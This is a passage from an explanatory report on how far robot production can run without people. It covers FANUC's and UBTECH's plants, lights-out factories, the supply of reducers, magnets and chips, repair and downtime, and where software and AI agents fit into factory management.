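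A third figure, of four people, is easier to believe but covers only part of the site. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a visitor who wrote that "you might see four people" on a factory floor the size of a football field. Tilley, a manufacturing specialist at the consultancy McKinsey, gives four workers per shift for one FANUC plant where robots build robots. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) reports that FANUC had 20 factories on the site, with more than 2,700 robots among them, when Anderson visited. FANUC (2026) reports that the whole group employed 10,113 people in March 2025 but does not say how many worked in production.

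### How a FANUC robot gets built

The machining plant at Tsukuba, which opened in September 2018, makes components for two of FANUC's robot families. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how parts move through it:

1. A robot picks raw workpieces out of a jumbled bin with an electromagnet or a suction gripper.
2. Driverless vehicles take them to one of 13 machining cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A robot finds the workpiece with a camera, grips it and loads it into a machine.
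3. A large robot holds the machined part and turns it while a small robot removes the rough edges.
4. Another automated system feeds parts to a machine that measures their dimensions.
5. A conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door.

In FANUC's robot factory, the company's own robots assemble new robots. Automatic transport then takes the new robots to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection and shipping.

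The machining cells run unmanned for long periods partly because they retry after small faults, such as a camera failing to find a part, instead of stopping to wait for a person. FANUC says it still finds visual inspection and screw inspection difficult to automate. People still work in the plant, and FANUC controls the temperature to protect them from heatstroke.

FANUC comes closer to a self-replicating machine population than most robot makers because it also makes many of the components. It can produce 220,000 servo motors a month, the kind that drive a robot's joints. If each had six joints, 15,400 robots would need 92,400 motors. FANUC also makes the amplifiers that power the motors, the sensors that track their position, and the controllers. Its machine shops use FANUC robots to cut parts for more FANUC robots. The process is still far from self-contained, since other companies supply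 the chips and many of the mechanical parts.

People have a larger part in making some of FANUC's other products. The table uses its June 2024 figures.

| Product | Monthly capacity | Who assembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Servo motors | 220,000 | Mostly robots, from picking the parts to packing |
| Servo amplifiers | 110,000 | Robots, including testing |
| Robots | 15,400 | Robots, in automated assembly systems |
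| Small machining centres | 2,500 | Robots for units such as tool changers; people and robots together for spindles |
| Plastic-moulding machines | 600 | People and robots together for heavy units |
| Wire-cutting machines | 150 | People and robots together for heavy units |

People here work beside collaborative robots, which have safety features for sharing a workspace. On the wire-cutting line, software tracks the assembly and gives instructions for each task, much as workers in the imaginary furniture factory follow instructions on a screen.

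FANUC automates most where volumes are highest. It has decades of experience, strong commercial reasons to use its own robots and no need to pay another company's prices for them, but people still work on the lines that make 150 or 600 machines a month. These low-volume products are also large and heavy, so volume may not be the only reason.

### UBTECH's robot every ten minutes

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, began production on 12 September 2026 at a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China. The company presents the plant as an example of robots building robots. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant can make 10,000 Walker S and Cruzr series humanoids a year.

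UBTECH's own robots do a narrow range of tasks at the plant. Two Cruzr models work with human operators to unstack goods, load pallets, and load and carry materials. These tasks supply the assembly line, but none of them involves joining parts.

*China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists collaborative arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators for final assembly. A power-assist manipulator bears the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it into place, which suggests that people still do much of the fitting. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of testing and a visual inspection before vehicles and driverless forklifts take it to automated storage. Software that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules the work and distributes the parts.

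When UBTECH announced the plant, it did not disclose the number of staff or their tasks. It also did not say what share of assembly steps the arms perform, how often people have to step in, or which components arrive finished from suppliers. "Robots building robots" could therefore describe a plant with 30 people on the line or one with 300.

UBTECH's figures allow a check on how long the plant would run. Making 10,000 robots at one every ten minutes takes

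10,000 × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours

One eight-hour shift on 250 working days provides 2,000 hours, which is enough to reach the stated capacity with time left for stoppages. If the line ran around the clock all year at the same pace, it would make more than 52,000 robots. The stated capacity therefore gives no reason to think that the plant runs unattended.

UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. Its new line could build that many in about 154 hours, or less than four working weeks, so the line's capacity doesn't show how many robots the company is making. But sales were up about twentyfold from roughly 45 a year earlier, so the company may soon need the rest of the capacity.

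### Why ten minutes is not the time needed to build a robot

An assembly line divides a long job into short steps and works on many units at once. If a robot needs 20 hours of work, split into 120 steps of ten minutes, the first robot comes off the line after 20 hours and another follows every ten minutes. Each robot still spends 20 hours on the line.

A general rule, known as Little's law, connects the quantities:

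units in progress = units finished per hour × hours each unit spends in progress

In the example, the line holds 6 × 20 = 120 robots at any moment. UBTECH tests each robot for at least 4 hours, so at its full speed of 6 robots an hour, the test area must hold at least 24 robots. The full build must take longer than the 4 hours of testing, but UBTECH has not said how much longer.

The interval also doesn't show how much human work goes into each robot. At one robot every 10 minutes, a line with 30 workers uses 5 hours of human work per robot, and a line with 300 uses 50. A plant can halve its interval by adding a second line with just as many workers, without automating anything. Hours of human work per robot would be a much better measure of automation, but we cannot calculate it from what UBTECH has published.

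None of this includes the time to make motors, gearboxes, batteries and chips, which reach final assembly already finished.

### Agile Robots' plant in Munich

*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines in Munich where the German company Agile Robots uses robots to assemble other robots, including its humanoid, Agile ONE. People still handle the robots' hands and the final assembly. The company aimed to ship thousands of units in 2026.

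Hands are an exception, because building them takes the dexterity that has been hardest to give robots. A humanoid hand packs many small joints, and usually wires or tendons, into very little space. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle similarly listed routing wiring and fitting sensors among the assembly jobs that remained largely manual. A population of robots that cannot assemble hands depends on people for the part it most needs in order to replace human workers.

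### Lights-out factories in practice

Machining was the first factory work to run unattended. Besides FANUC, the Japanese toolmaker Yamazaki built a plant that needed six people on each of two shifts and nobody on the third, according to the November 1981 newspaper report *Japan builds factory with no workers*. A conventional plant would have needed 250 people a shift. The Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On* reports that Yamazaki's American arm, Mazak, ran its Kentucky machine shop with nobody in the building from midnight to 8 a.m.

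A Mazak executive said that if something went wrong at night, the machine tried to find the problem itself, and if it failed, it shut down until morning. An empty building at night is therefore poor evidence that machines can handle their own faults, since the company may accept some lost production. Some managers prefer to have the machine stop. One told the reporter of *Working Without Workers* that people on the floor tend to find ways to keep a faulty process going, and that he would rather come in to a broken machine and look for the cause.

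Assembly has been harder to run unattended than machining. Freitas and Merkle report that Haas Automation, an American toolmaker, ran its machine shop for two shifts, the second almost unattended, but its assembly department for only one. In machining, a clamp holds one solid part in a known position while a tool repeats a programmed path, whereas an assembly robot has to bring together several parts whose positions vary slightly, and some of them bend.

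Philips, the Dutch electronics company, has automated most of the assembly of its electric razors. At its razor plant in the Netherlands, which Tilley cites, 128 robots work with nine production workers, who check quality at the end of the process. Razors suit automation because Philips makes many of them to the same design and they are light enough for small, fast robots to handle.

### Is the "dark factory" a myth?

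*Lights-Out Automation*, in the trade magazine Assembly, strictly defines a lights-out factory as one where human hands never touch the product at any point in manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle mention an IBM keyboard factory in Texas that met this standard but kept engineers and technicians on site to look after the machines. Whether it was a dark factory depends on whether the definition allows people in the building.

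In *The 'Dark Factory' Myth*, Nieves (2026) argues that the label "dark factory" is misleading. He accepts that robots do most of the welding, painting and material handling in some plants, but says these plants work best when they make large numbers of a standard product. They still depend on people to program, calibrate and supervise the machines, adapt them when the product changes, install flexible parts and respond to unexpected defects. Nieves runs Plus One Robotics, so he has an interest in how manufacturers buy robots, though not an obvious one in understating what robots can do.

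Earlier evidence supports him on faults. *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots* (Yamafuji, 2009) studied why automatic assembly lines stopped, based on visits to seven plants at seven companies. One of the most frequent and serious troubles was a minor stoppage caused by a part failing to feed properly. Even where machines did all the direct work, the plants needed people to clear these stoppages. Yamafuji called these people "a human island" in an automated line.

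Several companies have also tried to automate too much at once. Tesla's heavily automated Model 3 line fell well behind its production targets, and in 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, lists Tesla with Adidas's shoe factories in Germany and the United States and Stanley Black & Decker's tool factory in Texas as efforts that cast doubt on lights-out production. These cases show that automating a new line is risky, but they are weaker evidence about what is possible now, since the robots Tesla installed coped poorly with parts in unexpected positions.

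Newer plants partly overcome these problems. Tsukuba's robots take parts from jumbled bins, change grippers to suit the workpiece and retry after a failed attempt, which prevents some of the stoppages that Yamafuji found. UBTECH says it can build several models on the same line because rotating worktables and driverless vehicles replace a fixed conveyor. If so, a plant no longer has to make one unchanging product for years to justify its robots. Nieves himself reports that analysts expect at least one fully automated car assembly plant in China or the United States by 2030.

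This evidence answers the claim that automation is narrow better than the claim that it relies on undisclosed staff. UBTECH has not said how many people work on its flexible line, and much of the line's flexibility may come from them. FANUC's evidence is stronger because the company has run unmanned machining for more than four decades and describes which steps it still cannot automate. Even at FANUC, "lights-out" describes the machining cells at night and on weekends much better than it describes the whole company. AMT similarly advises most manufacturers to think of lights-out processes instead of lights-out manufacturing.

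### The plants and the human roles

The table covers the six human roles in a factory at each of the four best-described plants. "Unclear" means the company has published too little to tell. The entries for design and ownership are partly inferred from the fact that no company has suggested that machines do either on their own.

| Role | FANUC | UBTECH, Liuzhou | Agile Robots, Munich | Philips razors |
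|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Robots do most machining and robot assembly; people do some inspection and help build heavy machines | Robots move materials and arms help with assembly; people work beside them | Robots assemble many parts; people do hands and final assembly | Robots do most assembly; nine people check quality |
| Repair | Cells retry after small faults; people do the rest | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
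| Supply | Makes its own motors, controllers and many machined parts; buys other parts | Unclear how much it buys | Relies partly on Chinese suppliers | Unclear |
| Design | People | People, with simulation software | People | People |
| Management | People, with software that monitors machines and guides some workers | Software schedules work and distributes parts; people's share unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
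| Ownership | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |

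## Which parts, materials and repairs must still come from outside?

Even FANUC buys its chips and many of its mechanical parts. Most makers of humanoid robots and small drones buy far more, and all of them rely on people to repair what breaks.

### A humanoid's parts

The parts of a humanoid robot cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Actuators, the units that move the joints, account for about half of that cost.

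| Parts | Share of parts cost | Examples of outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and Leaderdrive (gearboxes); SKF (roller screws) |
| Sensors | 10–20% | ATI and OnRobot (force sensors) |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | Nvidia (main computer) |
| Structure | 5–10% | Metal and car-parts suppliers |
| Battery | 5–10% | CATL, LG Energy Solution, Panasonic and Samsung SDI (cells) |

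The easiest parts to buy are those that carmakers already use, such as battery cells, cameras and standard bearings. Notebookcheck reports that Boston Dynamics replaced as many custom parts as possible in its latest Atlas humanoid with parts from the car supply chain. Force sensors are harder to get in large numbers because cars and phones create little demand for them and each sensor needs careful calibration.

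No supplier yet sells a standard humanoid actuator, so Tesla and others design their own motors and gearboxes. They still need materials from outside. Tesla's Optimus robot uses rare-earth magnets, and Elon Musk has said that a shortage of them affected production.

### Why precision reducers run out first

An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, or torque, but a robot's knee or shoulder has to move slowly with a lot of torque. A precision reducer is a gearbox that lowers the speed and raises the torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, it turns 3,000 revolutions a minute into 30 and multiplies the torque by 100, minus losses to friction. It has to be precise because any looseness in the gears causes a larger position error further along the limb. If a shoulder has a sixtieth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can move by 0.2 millimetres.

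*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares the world's output of each major component with the number in one robot. The report's humanoid uses three kinds of reducer. Planetary gearboxes, in which small gears circle a central one, carry the load in joints such as those of the thighs. Cycloidal reducers, in which a disc rolls off-centre inside a ring of pins, are common in elbows. Strain wave gears, in which a thin steel cup flexes against a toothed ring, fit into tight spaces such as wrists.

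Dividing annual supply by the number in each robot gives the most humanoids that the supply could support:

- Planetary: 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000
- Cycloidal: 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000
- Strain wave: 12 million ÷ 12 = 1 million

Every robot needs all three kinds, so the limit is 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Doubling the output of planetary gearboxes alone would not raise the limit, because there would still be only enough cycloidal reducers for 500,000.

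| Component | Humanoids a year that world supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders (measure a joint's position) | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws (turn rotation into a straight push) | 1,500,000 |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
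| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The true limits are lower, because these ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the world's entire supply. Industrial robot arms also use cycloidal reducers, and if each of the roughly 570,000 arms that companies made in 2025 used two, arms would take more than half of the supply. But the world makes enough cameras, bearings, batteries and wires for even a hundredfold increase in robot production.

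McKinsey is more concerned about strain wave gears, because few companies make them and the tolerances are tighter. It considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale up. The disagreement probably arises because Denain and Rivière count what factories make now, while McKinsey judges how hard it would be to make more. Both regard reducers as a serious constraint.

Denain and Rivière expect the limit to rise quickly. Reducers can be made without clean rooms, and their tolerances are measured in micrometres rather than the nanometres of chipmaking. Chinese companies are already expanding and accepting lower margins than the established Japanese ones. Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. If demand suddenly surged, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough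 for 5 to 15 million.

If the supply of reducers quadrupled and nothing else changed, there would be enough reducers for 2 million humanoids, but only enough torque sensors and encoders for 1.25 million. Denain and Rivière think their figures for the sensors and encoders are probably too low, because makers publish little about their output.

Dexterous hands would increase the demand for reducers. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Optimus and 50 more in its latest hands, while Denain and Rivière put the number at roughly 50 per hand. They estimate that such hands could at least triple the number of reducers in a robot, but note that warehouse work does not require them. Building robots may well require dexterous hands, so this shortage would probably affect a machine population more than a warehouse operator.

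Even so, reducers limit how fast a population could grow more than they limit its ability to make all its own parts. Making a reducer mostly means cutting, hardening and grinding steel, and machining has a longer record of running unattended than any other factory work.

### A drone's parts

Ukrainian companies assembled 95% of the drones that Ukraine's defence ministry supplied in 2024, but they import much of what goes into them. *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study by Ukraine's Snake Island Institute, traced the parts through trade data, interviews and a survey of 30 manufacturers.

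| Part | What Ukrainian companies do | What they import |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Cut or mould it | Much of the carbon fibre |
| Flight controller | Design it, solder on the parts, load the software | Chips and most bare circuit boards |
| Motor | Some companies make their own | Magnets, or the whole motor |
| Battery | Assemble the pack | Cells |
| Thermal camera | Design and assemble it | Lenses and sensors |
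| Radio | Build transmitters and antennas | Radio chips and filters |

A flight controller from the Ukrainian company Tykho has a processor from a European maker, motion sensors from a Japanese one and a pressure sensor from a German one. The chip that overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video comes only from China. Other countries make components that could replace it, but they cost more.

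The institute describes the cost of avoiding Chinese parts as prohibitive. A Chinese power transistor costs $0.20 to $0.30 and a Western equivalent $1 to $1.50, so replacing the 24 that four motors typically need would add about $24 to a drone. That is around 5% of the cost of an armed Ukrainian drone, which *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025) puts at $500 or less. The institute's comparison also exaggerates the gap, because it sets Chinese bulk prices against Western retail prices. Similar increases across every component would still add up.

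China's share of Ukraine's drone component imports fell from nearly 90% by value in early 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025. Some of the drop may reflect a change in shipping route, because Ukrainian companies also buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in countries such as Poland. All but one of the companies in the survey still imported something from China.

Russian buyers have bought some of the Chinese factories that make drone motors. Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of TAF Drones, was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 four-motor drones, when Russians bought the plant. Another Ukrainian company found Chinese motors easier to order after a large Russian customer bought production lines and moved one to Russia. Moving machinery quickly raises closure, the share of its needs that a production system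 makes for itself, but a relocated motor line still needs magnets from outside.

### Magnets, lithium and graphite

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Drone Supply Chain War* that policymakers pay too much attention to airframes and software and too little to materials. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of neodymium magnets, so a drone with four motors needs 20 to 60 grams. Ukraine can make up to 200,000 FPV drones a month, which would take 4 to 12 tonnes of magnets.

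CSIS's figures for China's share of production are all somewhat lower than those of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The table's magnet figure comes from an IEA analysis of rare earths. Its lithium and graphite figures come from *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), in which BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, summarises the IEA's July 2026 outlook.

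| Material | China's share, CSIS | China's share, IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Sintered rare-earth magnets | About 90% | 94% in 2024 |
| Refined lithium | About two-thirds | 74% |
| Graphite for batteries | Over 70% | 94% |

China's share of rare-earth refining, the stage before magnet-making, has started to fall, from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, as plants in the United States and Malaysia expanded, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). Magnet-making outside China is growing more slowly. Existing plants there and their planned expansions would meet less than 20% of the demand outside China in 2035. One technique for improving magnets has only one equipment supplier outside China, where the equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as in China.

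In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and some carmakers abroad had to cut or stop production. China announced much broader controls that October but suspended them. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

CSIS also warns about the supply of carbon fibre, because only a few companies make the aerospace grade and they cannot expand production quickly. It recommends stockpiling magnets, carbon fibre and battery materials. These stockpiles would be cheap for the protection they offer. The IEA estimates that holding a year's supply of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. Manufacturers can also use less of these materials. Japan cut its demand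 for rare earths by 30% after an earlier round of Chinese export controls in 2010.

China's share of a material shows which government could cut off the supply, but it doesn't show whether machines could make the material. A machine population that included China's magnet plants, lithium refineries and graphite works would have all three inside it. Closure depends more on the length of the supply chain. Many minor metals are by-products of copper, zinc and lead smelting, so a population that needed them would probably need the smelters too. Refining copper, lithium and rare earths takes sulphuric acid, which requires sulphur. When conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it disrupted about half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade, and sulphuric acid prices surged.

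### Why chips are the hardest part to make

Chipmakers start with silicon in which only about one atom in a billion is foreign. They need this purity because they control how a transistor behaves by adding tiny amounts of other elements, sometimes one atom for every ten million of silicon. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the layer below and add more material. They repeat this dozens of times, aligning each layer with the last. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so they work in clean rooms.

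Few companies can supply chipmaking equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has sold the machines that print the finest patterns. Drones can use much simpler chips, but the Snake Island Institute notes that even basic power transistors require photolithography lines and precise chemical processing, which Ukraine does not have. The IEA found that producers outside China depend on one or two equipment suppliers to refine ultra-pure gallium and to make compound semiconductors, which combine several elements. CSIS says a military drone needs gallium-nitride chips for its radio amplifiers, and that the few Western plants making such specialised semiconductors need years to expand.

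Gallium itself is another constraint, because China supplied 99% of it in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). China has suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, but Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that exports for American military use remain prohibited. American drone makers that supply the military therefore get little relief.

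Chip plants also consume materials that don't become part of the chip, such as helium. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the conflict in the Middle East disrupted helium production in Qatar, which affected chipmaking. The machines that make chips also contain chips themselves, along with lasers, lenses, vacuum pumps and precise motors. A machine population that adds a chip plant therefore requires an unusually large number of new kinds of part. This is why Ellery proposed vacuum tubes, and why Metzger and colleagues left chipmaking until their fifth generation of machines.

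A population could make simple transistors on older equipment and import only its processors. It would then import fewer chips, but would still need to import the ones that do the robots' planning. Atlas, for example, runs on Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*.

### Could a population simply stockpile its chips?

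A robot factory may not need a chip plant nearby, because chips are light and keep well. If each robot needs half a kilogram of chips and circuit boards, the supply for 100,000 robots weighs 50 tonnes and would fit on one large cargo aircraft. McKinsey does not expect chips to run short, and thinks the harder problem is combining processors, controllers and software into a system safe enough to certify.

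Light parts are also hard to block. At least $67 million of Chinese parts and materials, including microchips, reached sanctioned Russian drone makers in 2023 and 2024, according to the Snake Island Institute.

A stockpile would be expensive, though. By McKinsey's figures, computing and control cost $3,000 to $22,500 per robot, or $300 million to $2.25 billion for 100,000 robots. If production doubled every year, a stockpile that would last ten years at the current rate would run out in about three and a half.

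The argument for importing chips is convincing for a company or an army that knows roughly how many robots it wants. It is much weaker for a population that has to keep growing on its own, because outsiders would have to keep expanding the chip plants to match.

### How much downtime can a factory tolerate?

A population with every part it needed would still shrink if it could not repair itself. Availability is the share of the time that a machine is ready to work:

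availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

In a 30-day month of continuous running (720 hours), 99% availability allows 7.2 hours of stoppages, and 99.99% allows about 4 minutes. A machine that fails every 99 hours and takes an hour to fix has 99% availability. To reach 99.99% with hour-long repairs, it could fail only once every 9,999 hours, or nearly 14 months. If it still failed every 99 hours, each repair could take no more than 36 seconds.

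Keeping machines available is harder without people on the floor. If a fault that takes an hour to fix has to wait seven hours for the morning shift, a machine's availability drops from 99% to about 93%. A production line also runs less of the time than its individual machines. If 50 machines work in sequence, with no stock of parts between them, and each has 99% availability, the line runs only about 60% of the time. At 99.99% each, it runs 99.5% of the time.

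Makers of industrial robot arms claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. Sickler (2019) doubted these claims in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, pointing out that the same companies were launching software to predict breakdowns. Even at 40,000 hours, 1,000 arms running continuously would have about 18 failures a month, which people or other machines would have to repair.

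Humanoids have a much shorter record. The American company Figure AI ran its second-generation humanoids for over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded metal parts for welding. The forearm failed most often, so the company redesigned the wrist electronics. Figure AI aimed for shifts in which no one had to pause or reset a robot, but its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* does not give the actual number of interventions. It also aimed to load all the parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. At 84 seconds a cycle, a 10-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so the robots could meet that target and still fail in four cycles a shift.

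In 2026 three of the company's newer robots took turns sorting packages at a conveyor for 200 hours. The company's chief executive said they handled 249,560 packages with no failures, though heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* notes that they dropped or misplaced some. An investor said in Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* that the conveyor was a loop that kept bringing back the same packages. The run was too short to establish high reliability, because a robot that failed every 67 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 200 hours without a failure.

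Robots that take turns can keep a job going even if none of them is very reliable. If each of four robots is available 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one is available 99.99% of the time. But the machine population must then build four robots to fill one post.

### What can robots service themselves?

Robots have made the most progress with charging. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, compared with shifts of 8 to 12 hours. Figure's robots walk to a wireless charger when their batteries run low. Boston Dynamics says Atlas runs for about four hours and can change its own batteries in under three minutes. That would keep it available almost 99% of the time if nothing else went wrong.

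People still do most of the repairs. A trained person can replace an Atlas limb in under five minutes, but Humanoid Guide's *Atlas humanoid robot by Boston Dynamics* says that on-site teams do this, not other robots. At BMW's engine plant at Hams Hall in England, the four-legged robot Spot helps to find faults by checking equipment, and people fix them. A technical lead there said in Boston Dynamics' *Spot inspires innovation at BMW Group plant* that having Spot take over inspections would give experienced staff more time for preventive maintenance.

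Researchers have automated several individual repairs:

- In 2019 a team at the University of Tokyo taught a robot to tighten its own screws, as IEEE Spectrum's *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves* reports. The team had to give it a model showing where the screws were.
- A pair of robot arms in the Aloha Unleashed project replaced another robot's gripper without human control, according to New Atlas' *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots*.
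- A robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany can take apart a broken machine and change its plan when something does not come off as expected. eWeek's *KIT Robot Adapts Mid-Task to Disassemble Broken Machines* found no commercial use of it yet.

Building robots from modules can make them easier to repair. *Unit-Assembly Module Design Enabling Easy Disassembly and Automatic Assembly for Recyclable Robots* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes modules that disconnect easily and shows that a robot arm could join a sample of them. The paper leaves automatic assembly of the full nine-module robot to future work.

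Swapping a limb gets a robot back to work quickly, but the faulty limb still needs repair or replacement. A population that cannot repair limbs therefore needs a steady supply of spares. Suppose a million humanoids each have six planetary reducers, and a tenth of the reducers wear out every year. Keeping those robots running, without adding any more, would take 600,000 new reducers a year, a fifth of the world's current output.

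## Can software do the work of factory managers?

Someone has to order those replacement reducers before the old ones wear out, and decide which robots to take off the line while technicians fit the new parts. Software has made some routine management decisions for decades, as Ingersoll-Rand's computer did in the 1970s. By 2026 companies were also giving some less routine decisions to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can take many actions in a row towards a goal.

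### Decisions from seconds to years

| Time scale | Typical decisions | What software does | What people mostly still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | How far to move a joint; whether to retry a failed grip | Machine controllers decide almost everything | Set limits, clear faults |
| Hours to days | Which order goes first, on which machine, with which parts | Manufacturing operations software and optimisers make the schedule | Set priorities, handle exceptions |
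| Weeks | How much to buy and from whom; how many people to put on a shift | Planning software calculates quantities | Choose suppliers, negotiate, hire |
| Months to years | What to make; whether to build another line | Simulations test designs and layouts | Decide and pay |

At the shortest time scale, a controller reads the position of a robot's joint many times a second, compares it with the planned position and corrects the motor. Nobody could do this by hand, so industrial robots have always relied on automatic control.

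Manufacturing operations management software runs the day's production. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* describes how the software coordinates machines to follow the plan and alerts people when they need to step in. Engineers often use it with a digital twin, a virtual copy of a product and the process that makes it, to test a production line before paying for the real one.

UBTECH's humanoid plant in Liuzhou uses both. According to Kanchwala, the system that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules work, distributes parts and monitors quality throughout production. Each robot has a serial number, so the company can trace how it was made. These functions all belong to the table's second row. UBTECH has not said that the system chooses suppliers, hires staff or decides which robots to make.

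An optimiser is a program that searches for the best schedule by some measure. Suppose a machine has three jobs that take 1, 3 and 8 hours. If it does the longest first, they finish after 8, 11 and 12 hours, an average of 10.3. If it does the shortest first, they finish after 1, 4 and 12 hours, an average of 5.7. But if a customer needs the 8-hour job within 9 hours, the best order that meets the deadline is 1, 8, 3, with an average of 7.3. Ten jobs can run in more than 3.6 million orders, so a computer has an advantage over a person. But someone still has to decide whether a short average wait matters more than that customer's deadline.

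Purchasing software often uses a simple rule to decide when to order more of a part:

reorder point = daily use × delivery time in days + safety stock

If a plant uses 240 gearboxes a day, delivery takes 20 working days, and managers want 600 in reserve, the software should order more when 5,400 are left. The calculation is easy to automate. Managers find it harder to decide how large the reserve should be and whether to trust the supplier's delivery time.

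Even Siemens, which sells this software, agrees with Nieves that lights-out production becomes harder when a factory makes many variants of a product.

### A late delivery, level by level

Suppose the plant in the last example makes 40 robots a day, which is UBTECH's stated capacity spread over 250 working days. Each robot needs six of the gearboxes. One morning the plant has 600 left, and the supplier reports that the delivery due that day will be five working days late.

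The machine controllers have no information about deliveries, so if nothing else changes, the robots continue at the normal rate for two and a half days. Then an arm reaches into an empty tray, tries again and stops.

Scheduling software can prevent this if it receives the supplier's message. Suppose the plant also makes a second model that uses a different gearbox. If it builds 20 of each model a day, it uses only 120 of the scarce gearboxes a day, and the stock lasts exactly five days. The software can test the new schedule in the digital twin to see whether other stations would fall behind. But the plant will make 100 fewer of the first model, so someone has to decide which customers wait.

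The sooner a plant responds to a problem, the longer its remaining parts last. The Chinese appliance maker Midea (2026) reports that an AI agent at its plant in Thailand monitors 35 points in the supply chain and has cut the response time for exceptions, such as late materials, from 48 hours to under 12. In the example, a plant that responds after 48 hours has 120 gearboxes left, enough for one day of the mixed schedule, while one that responds within 12 hours has 480, enough for four days.

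Over the following weeks, a buyer might try another supplier, pay for air freight or negotiate compensation. Managers could also raise the reserve to 1,200 gearboxes, which would cover another five-day delay but tie up money in 600 more parts. These choices depend on prices, contracts and how much managers trust the supplier, and some of that information may exist only in conversations.

Over months, engineers could redesign the joint to accept a second maker's gearbox, or the owners could buy machines to make gearboxes themselves. Software can estimate the cost of each option, but the choice depends on how many robots the company expects to sell years from now and how much risk its owners will accept.

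### A four-layer design for automated 3D printing

Existing software often handles each of these tasks in a separate program. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *New Era Towards Autonomous Additive Manufacturing*, propose a way to join them up for additive manufacturing, the industrial term for 3D printing. They found that current systems use AI tools in a fragmented way and lack a high-level controller that makes decisions for the whole process. Their design has four layers:

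1. The knowledge layer gathers data from sensors, simulations and past work.
2. The generative solution layer uses language models and knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, to work out possible solutions.
3. The operational layer carries out the chosen solution with machines, robots and ordinary software. It also holds a pool of skills that the system can use.
4. The cognitive layer contains AI agents that assess the current state, choose skills from the pool, plan the work and learn from the results.

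Suppose a printed bracket comes out warped. The knowledge layer stores the temperature readings and the measured shape. The generative solution layer suggests turning the part on its side or printing it more slowly. An agent in the cognitive layer picks one of these, and the operational layer prints and measures another bracket. The knowledge layer then stores the result for the next job.

The paper reviews earlier work, and its four layers are a proposal. Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* calls the design a "new system" that the researchers developed, which makes it sound more complete than it is. Bingbing Li, who co-wrote the paper, told Defense One that the team hopes to reduce human operation "down to or close to zero". He still expects people to supervise robots and help them develop and test ways to handle unexpected events.

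Researchers have built narrower tools that could fit into such a design. *AgentAM* (2026) presents an AI agent that tunes the settings of a laser metal printer to deal with spatter and defects. Combining many such tools is harder, because a tool that works well alone may still cause problems for the next one.

Even a complete version of the software would cover only part of a manager's job. The tasks Defense One lists run from preparing the design file, through scheduling and printing, to the final machining. They do not include buying metal powder, taking on an unprofitable order or replacing the printer.

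### Factories with AI agents

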